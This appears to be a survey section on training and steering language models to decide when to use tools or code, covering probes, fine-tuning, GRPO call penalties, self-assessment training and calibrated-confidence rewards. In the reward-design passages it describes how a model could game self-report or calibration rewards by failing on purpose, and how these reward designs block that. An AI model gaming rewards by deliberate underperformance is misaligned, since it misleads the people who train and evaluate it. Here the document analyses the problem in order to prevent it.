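Longer instructions can help on one kind of request and hurt on another. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, asked models whether a request needed a tool. On a benchmark called Metatool, adding reasons for using tools and five examples to the prompt raised GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 61.3% to 84.4% and Llama 3 70B's from 68.8% to 84.6%, but Llama 3 8B gained less than four points. When the prompt also offered a particular tool, similar additions cut the 8B model's accuracy from 80.3% to 62.3%.

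### Overriding the model with a probe

A probe can help decide whether to use a tool without changing the model. To build one, called MeCo, Li and colleagues showed a model the same questions and answers under two prompts, one asking for strong self-assessment and one for weak, and found the main direction in which the activations differed. The model first answers "yes" or "no" to whether it needs a tool, and the probe scores the activations at that word. Correct "yes" answers tended to score higher than incorrect ones, while correct "no" answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. The software therefore uses a separate threshold for each word, fitted on example data, to decide whether to keep the model's answer.

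On Metatool, with a short prompt, MeCo raised the accuracy of the decision from 58.3% to 74.0% for Llama 3 8B, from 68.8% to 79.6% for Llama 3 70B and from 68.5% to 74.7% for Mistral 7B. Fitting a threshold to the model's own probability of "yes", which doesn't require a probe, gave 62.7%, 73.7% and 73.1% respectively, most of the gain for Mistral. With the longer prompt, MeCo added less than one point for the 70B model. Metatool also gives each request the same label for every model, however capable, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the final answers improved.

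Cheng and colleagues used labels based on each model's own results. When their need probe predicts that the model needs the tool, the software forces the token that opens a tool call. Otherwise, it blocks that token. They tested this on problems that were not in the probe's training data.

| Model and task | Mismatch before | Mismatch with probe | Mismatch if the model never called |
|---|---|---|---|
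| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 14.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 15.9 | 27.9 |

*Share of problems, in per cent, on which the tool call disagreed with the label, from Cheng and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their counts for the full datasets, so it is approximate for the test problems.*

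In all four cases, the probe beat a policy of never calling a tool. But for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, blocking every call would have produced about 27 of the 32 points of improvement. The result for Llama on arithmetic is better evidence that the probe helps, because never calling a tool would have made the mismatch slightly worse.

These figures measure agreement with a label. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many answers were right before and after the change, so the probe's effect on answer accuracy is unknown. Forcing the opening token also doesn't ensure that the model writes a valid call or uses the result properly. A useful test would compare answer accuracy and cost when using the probe, always calling the tool and never calling it.

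In another experiment, the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that predicts a tool call. This reversed the decision in at least 94.5% of cases, except when making Qwen3-8B search on TruthfulQA, where it worked in 66.2%. The experiment shows that this direction controls the call. However, the researchers pushed only on problems where they already knew the decision disagreed with the label, and a practical system would have to work out when to push.

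### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Here the examples are solutions that use tools only where the trainer thinks the model should. Qian and colleagues built over 3,000 of them about mathematics, current facts and users' unstated wishes. GPT-4o split each question into steps and labelled each step as needing a tool or not. It then worked through the steps, calling tools where the labels required them, and wrote a justification for each choice. The researchers trained five Llama and Mistral models to reproduce these solutions.

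They report that tool use fell by 24% and performance rose by 37%, but these are averages over very different tasks and measures. In mathematics, all five models made far fewer tool calls after training. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, went from 3.53 calls per problem to 0.94. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1.2 points over the best untrained or tool-free alternative, and for Mistral Small it fell from 76.0% to 69.75%. On questions about users' wishes, where using the tool meant asking the user a question, four of the five models made more calls after training.

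The trained models searched almost exactly once per question about current facts. Qian and colleagues call this near-optimal because every question needed up-to-date information, but a fixed rule to search once would have done the same. Another weakness is that GPT-4o's training labels were the same for a 7-billion-parameter model as for a 70-billion-parameter one, although the smaller model probably needs help with more steps.

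Fine-tuned models may also fail on new kinds of request. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 4,000 tool decisions written by GPT-4-turbo. Its accuracy on Metatool rose from 58.3% to 80.8%, more than MeCo achieved without training. But when the prompt offered a particular tool, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 61.0%.

### Learning the choice from the model's own results

The trainer can avoid borrowed labels by running both methods and using the results to choose between them. *To Code or not to Code?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when an important quantity is missing from the data. Here the missing quantity is the right choice between words and code for each problem.

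The procedure alternates between two steps. The expectation step runs the model with and without code and estimates how often each method succeeds. It then gives each method a weight that rises with its success rate and with how often the model already uses it. The maximisation step trains the model both to choose methods according to those weights and to solve the problems better.

Suppose a model uses code in 20% of its runs on a problem and text in the rest, with success rates of 85% and 70%. In the exact form of the method, the target for code is its share of the successful runs:

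0.2·0.85 / (0.2·0.85 + 0.8·0.70) = 23%.

One round of training would therefore raise the model's rate of choosing code only from 20% to 23%. If the success rates stayed the same, code would become the more common choice after eight rounds. Wang and colleagues use an adjustable version of this weighting, with eight runs per method. With so few runs, text would beat code by luck on about 15% of such problems and tie with it on another 19%. This noise is less of a problem for training than for a single decision, because training pools thousands of problems.

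An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Autonomous Code Integration for Math Language Models*, reports that training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 60.4% to 71.4% on MATH-500 and from 13.2% to 22.6% on the 2024 AIME. The starting scores come from the base model without code, so these gains combine better solving, access to Python and better choices. More relevantly, the trained model scored 7% higher when it chose for itself than when a prompt told it to use code.

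The researchers also report that the trained model chose the right method 89.5% of the time, compared with nearly 50% for existing models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeekMath. They defined the right method as the one that had succeeded under explicit instructions, so some methods may have counted as right because of a lucky run. Interpreting the 89.5% figure also requires knowing how often a model would be right if it always chose the same method.

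Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning explored the alternatives poorly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, receives a reward for each run and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. A base model trained this way used code in under 5% of its runs, so it had little opportunity to learn whether code would help. A model that was first fine-tuned on code examples drifted towards always or never using code on each problem, and its accuracy levelled off. A perfect chooser would also settle on one method for each problem, so the levelling off in accuracy is better evidence of poor exploration than the drift is.

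### Rewarding right answers with fewer calls

Reinforcement learning can discourage unnecessary calls by deducting reward for each one, but this may not work as intended. If a right answer scores 1 and each call deducts 0.25, a right answer after four calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with no calls.

A smaller deduction causes another problem in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO makes a group of runs on each problem and converts each reward R into an advantage,

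A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes runs with positive advantages more likely and runs with negative ones less likely. Suppose four runs all give the right answer, using 0, 1, 1 and 2 calls. If each call deducts 0.01, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A deduction of 0.5 per call gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the deduction. Fang and Sun (2026) point out in *AdaTIR* that training can therefore penalize a correct run just for using more calls than average.

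In a group with both right and wrong answers, differences in correctness dominate the standard deviation, so a small penalty has almost no effect. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, give this as the reason mild penalties fail to curb tool use. Their argument doesn't cover groups in which every run is right, where even a tiny penalty has its full effect.

Yan and colleagues calculate one advantage by comparing all the runs on correctness, and a separate one by comparing only the correct runs on how few tool calls they made. A correct run with T calls gets a reward of 1/(T + 1), which is 1 without a call and 0.5 with one. Wrong answers get no reward for using fewer calls. They trained a model called Metis to answer questions about images with code and search tools. Metis used tools 2% of the time, compared with 98% after ordinary GRPO, and was more accurate. This shows that most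 of the calls were unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that Metis can recognise the cases that need a tool, because a model that never called one would have behaved almost identically.

Separating the advantages also discards information about how many resources a call actually uses. Suppose half the runs on a problem use text and succeed 70% of the time, and the other half make one code call and succeed 85% of the time. On average, the correctness advantage then favours code by 0.36, while the efficiency advantage favours text by 1.54. Unless the trainer gives efficiency less than about a quarter of the weight of correctness, training will push the model towards text, even if calls use almost no resources and code is clearly the better choice.

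Fang and Sun penalise calls only in right answers to easy problems, and limit the penalty so that it rarely outweighs correctness. Their definition of easy is generous, since it covers any problem that more than 20% of the runs solve. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, instead vary the penalty with difficulty and make at least 2 of every 16 training runs tool-free. Without such runs, a model that always calls a tool provides no evidence of what it could do alone. The reward for a run with k more calls than necessary is multiplied by

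d + (1 − d)·e^(−βk),

where d is the share of runs that failed and β sets the strength of the penalty. On a problem that every run solves, d is 0 and the penalty applies in full. On one that almost every run fails, it nearly disappears.

Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on GSM8K, which Qian and colleagues also used.

| Training | Calls before | Calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
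|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Sun, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.02 | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 1.01 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Qian and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.53 | 0.76 | 83.2 | 83.4 |

*Tool calls per problem and accuracy in per cent on GSM8K. "Before" means ordinary GRPO in the first two rows and a prompted model in the third.*

Chen and colleagues' model still makes about one call per school problem, although the original model solved 90.2% of them without tools. One possible reason is that the tool-free training runs came from a different prompt, which forbade tools, so the model may not have learned to skip them under its normal prompt. Their method worked better on search. Over four sets of factual questions, calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question, and the overlap with the correct answers rose from 46.8% to 51.6%.

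Fang and Sun's model kept using tools on harder problems, averaging 1.45 calls per problem on the 2024 AIME. Accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1% on that set but fell from 74.7% to 72.3% on AMC 2023, another competition set. With tools off, their model beat the ordinary GRPO model by 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME, so training had also improved its reasoning in words. A router fitted to the model's old success rates would need new measurements after such training.

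### Removing the choice

If code is nearly always the better method, training a model to use it well may be worth more than teaching it to choose. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) presents an approach called THINC. The model writes one short plan in words, then solves the problem only by writing programs, each based on the results of the previous ones. One problem was to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. In its plan, the model rewrote the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. It then counted 70 such numbers with one program and checked the count with others.

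The THINC models are Qwen3 models fine-tuned on 12,200 solutions from a larger model, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 78.1% on five sets of competition problems. ASTER-4B, trained from the same starting model to alternate between words and code, averaged 73.8%. The starting model scored 65.0% when reasoning in words and 62.6% when prompted to use Python. THINC also made fewer tool calls than ASTER, averaging 6.1 per problem compared with 11.1.

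Fine-tuning alone lowered the average to 48.1%, so the improvement came from the reinforcement learning that followed. When THINC's first three programs all crashed, it still reached the right answer at least 64% of the time. The final answer appeared in the interpreter's output in 99.2% of runs, although a program can print an answer the model has already worked out.

Hwang and colleagues tested only small models on competition mathematics, and their training problems all had positive whole numbers as answers. The approach suits problems like these, but it would suit questions about dates or the meaning of a text less well, since code has sometimes lowered scores on them. Because the model writes no reasoning between programs, it may also have less chance to notice when a faulty interpreter returns a plausible but false result.

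### Training a model to judge its own ability

A model can also learn to forecast its own success, and software can then use the forecasts to choose a method. An unusual risk is that the training may change the ability the model is learning to forecast.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six Qwen3 and OLMo2 models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They first ran each model five times on each problem. They labelled a mathematics problem solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question solvable if at least three were. They then compared fine-tuning on these labels with reinforcement learning that gave +1 for a decision matching the label and −1 otherwise.

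| Training of Qwen3-4B | Quality of decisions (macro F1) | Solving ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the label alone | 0.41 | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own explanation and the label | 0.65 | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanation and the label | 0.64 | 96.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% |

*Results on mathematics, from Yang and colleagues. Macro F1 gives equal weight to "solve" and "delegate" decisions, and 1 is perfect.*

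Fine-tuning on a bare label taught Qwen3-4B to produce labels but destroyed most of its ability to solve problems. Across the six models, this training preserved an average of 33.7% of solving ability in mathematics and 19.9% in science, while reinforcement learning preserved all of it. The researchers detected the damage because they ran every model again after training. If they had scored the models against labels from before training, a model that had lost its skill could still have appeared to assess its own ability accurately.

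A model can choose to solve about as many problems as it is able to solve and still often choose wrongly. After fine-tuning with a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had chosen to solve every problem. Reinforcement learning raised the share of right decisions to 87.8%. Its advantage was smaller in science, where the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B models that gave explanations made slightly better decisions than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

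On mathematics, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 after writing about 151 tokens, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five full answers. Yang and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to other datasets and helped route problems between a local model and a larger one. The labels record whether at least one of five runs succeeded, not the probability that a single run will succeed. A mathematics problem that the model solves 20% of the time therefore has a 67% chance of being marked as solvable, but a user who wants one reliable answer should usually delegate such a problem.

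Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model factual questions and, in a separate prompt for each, whether it knew the answer. They then trained the model with an evolution strategy, which meant making many copies with small random changes to the parameters, scoring each copy on both prompts, and moving the model towards the changes that scored well. This method can reward consistency between two separate prompts without tracing how each parameter affected the result.

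If training rewarded only accurate self-reports, a model could score perfectly by answering everything wrongly and always saying "no". Park and colleagues prevent this by giving 2 points for a right answer with "yes", 1 for any answer with "no", and 0 for a wrong answer with "yes". If the model answers correctly with probability q, saying "yes" earns 2q points on average and saying "no" earns 1, so it should say "yes" when q is above one half. Failing deliberately never earns more points than trying. But once the model says "no", a right answer earns no more than a wrong one, so the reward does nothing to preserve partial knowledge.

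Before training, Qwen2.5-3B said "yes" to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, those figures were 71% and 31%. Its discrimination score, which corrects for a general tendency to say "yes", rose from 0.29 to 1.02. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.95 without this training. Accuracy on the questions themselves rose from 35.7% to 51.2% for Qwen2.5-3B but fell by one point for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

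Some training methods don't use an answer key. *KnowRL* (2025) uses a consensus reward, which favours verdicts that the model repeats. A model that always says it can solve a problem would earn this reward even if it always failed, so such methods need to be tested against actual results.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The decision rule needs probabilities, which yes-or-no answers don't provide. Training a model only to give right answers can make its stated confidence worse calibrated, as it did for the search agent that Xuan and colleagues studied. They also trained agents for both accuracy and calibration.

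A simple reward of this kind takes correctness c, which is 1 or 0, and subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score. If p is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (p − c)².

If the model's true chance of success is q, its average reward is q² − (p − q)². This is highest when the stated confidence p equals q, and it rises as the model answers more accurately. With q at 0.7, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while stating 95% earns 0.43. Both terms of the reward are necessary. If the trainer rewarded only −(p − c)², a model that stated 70% and was right 70% of the time would average −0.21, while a model that failed on purpose and stated 0% would score 0, the highest possible score.

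This reward covers only one method at a time. Training a model to choose between text and code would require scoring a forecast for each. Wang and colleagues' expectation step already produces the runs needed for this.

### Choosing a remedy

In an illustrative example, half the problems are calculations, which the model solves 50% of the time in text and 95% with code. The other half depend on careful reading, and the model solves 90% of these in text and 75% with code. The overall success rates (70% for text, 85% for code) and the points are the same as in the earlier example. Using a chooser, whether a router or the model itself, deducts half a point.

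| Policy | Right answers | Average deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always text | 70% | 1 | 69 |
| Always code | 85% | 5 | 80 |
| Chooser that picks the better method 60% of the time | 80.5% | 3.5 | 77 |
| Chooser that picks it 75% of the time | 85% | 3.5 | 81.5 |
| Chooser that picks it 90% of the time | 89.5% | 3.5 | 86 |
| Text first, then code if a free checker rejects the answer | 97.5% | 2.5 | 95 |
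| Both methods, siding with code when they disagree | 85% | 6 | 79 |
| Both methods, with a person settling disagreements | 99.9% | 12.4 | 87.5 |

*An invented comparison. It assumes that text and code fail independently on each problem, that two wrong answers match 5% of the time, and that a person deducts 15 points and is always right.*

The first step is to run both methods several times on a sample of the problems the system will face. If one method is at least as good on nearly every kind of problem, it makes sense to use that method everywhere. Otherwise a chooser may help, but in the example it has to be right 70% of the time just to match always using code.

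If a reliable checker is available, such as a set of tests for a program, a system can first try the method that uses fewer resources and switch if the check fails. This approach needs no forecast, and in the example it has the highest score by a wide margin. Its advantage would be smaller if the checker used a lot of resources or accepted many wrong answers.

Without a checker, an outside router makes sense when the mix of problems is stable and there are enough past results to train it. It should learn each method's success rate, unlike the router that Zhou and colleagues built. Self-routing is more useful when problems are too varied or too new for past results to cover them. It should be relied on only if tests show that the model's choices beat both the best fixed method and random choices that use each method as often as the model does. If they don't, reinforcement learning on the model's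 own results is a better remedy than another instruction, provided someone measures accuracy and solving ability again afterwards.

Running both methods without a checker makes sense when mistakes have serious consequences and someone can resolve differences between the answers. If the software always uses the code answer when the two differ, the text run doesn't improve accuracy.

A change in the mix of problems can reverse the ranking. If nine problems in ten depend on careful reading, always using code scores 72 and always using text scores 85. The chooser that is right 90% of the time scores 86.5, almost the same as before, if it is equally accurate on both kinds of problem. The chooser may do much worse on a kind of problem it has never seen. One way to check for this is to run the unchosen method as well on a random 2% of problems and grade both answers. Not counting the grading, this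 deducts at most 0.1 points per problem on average.
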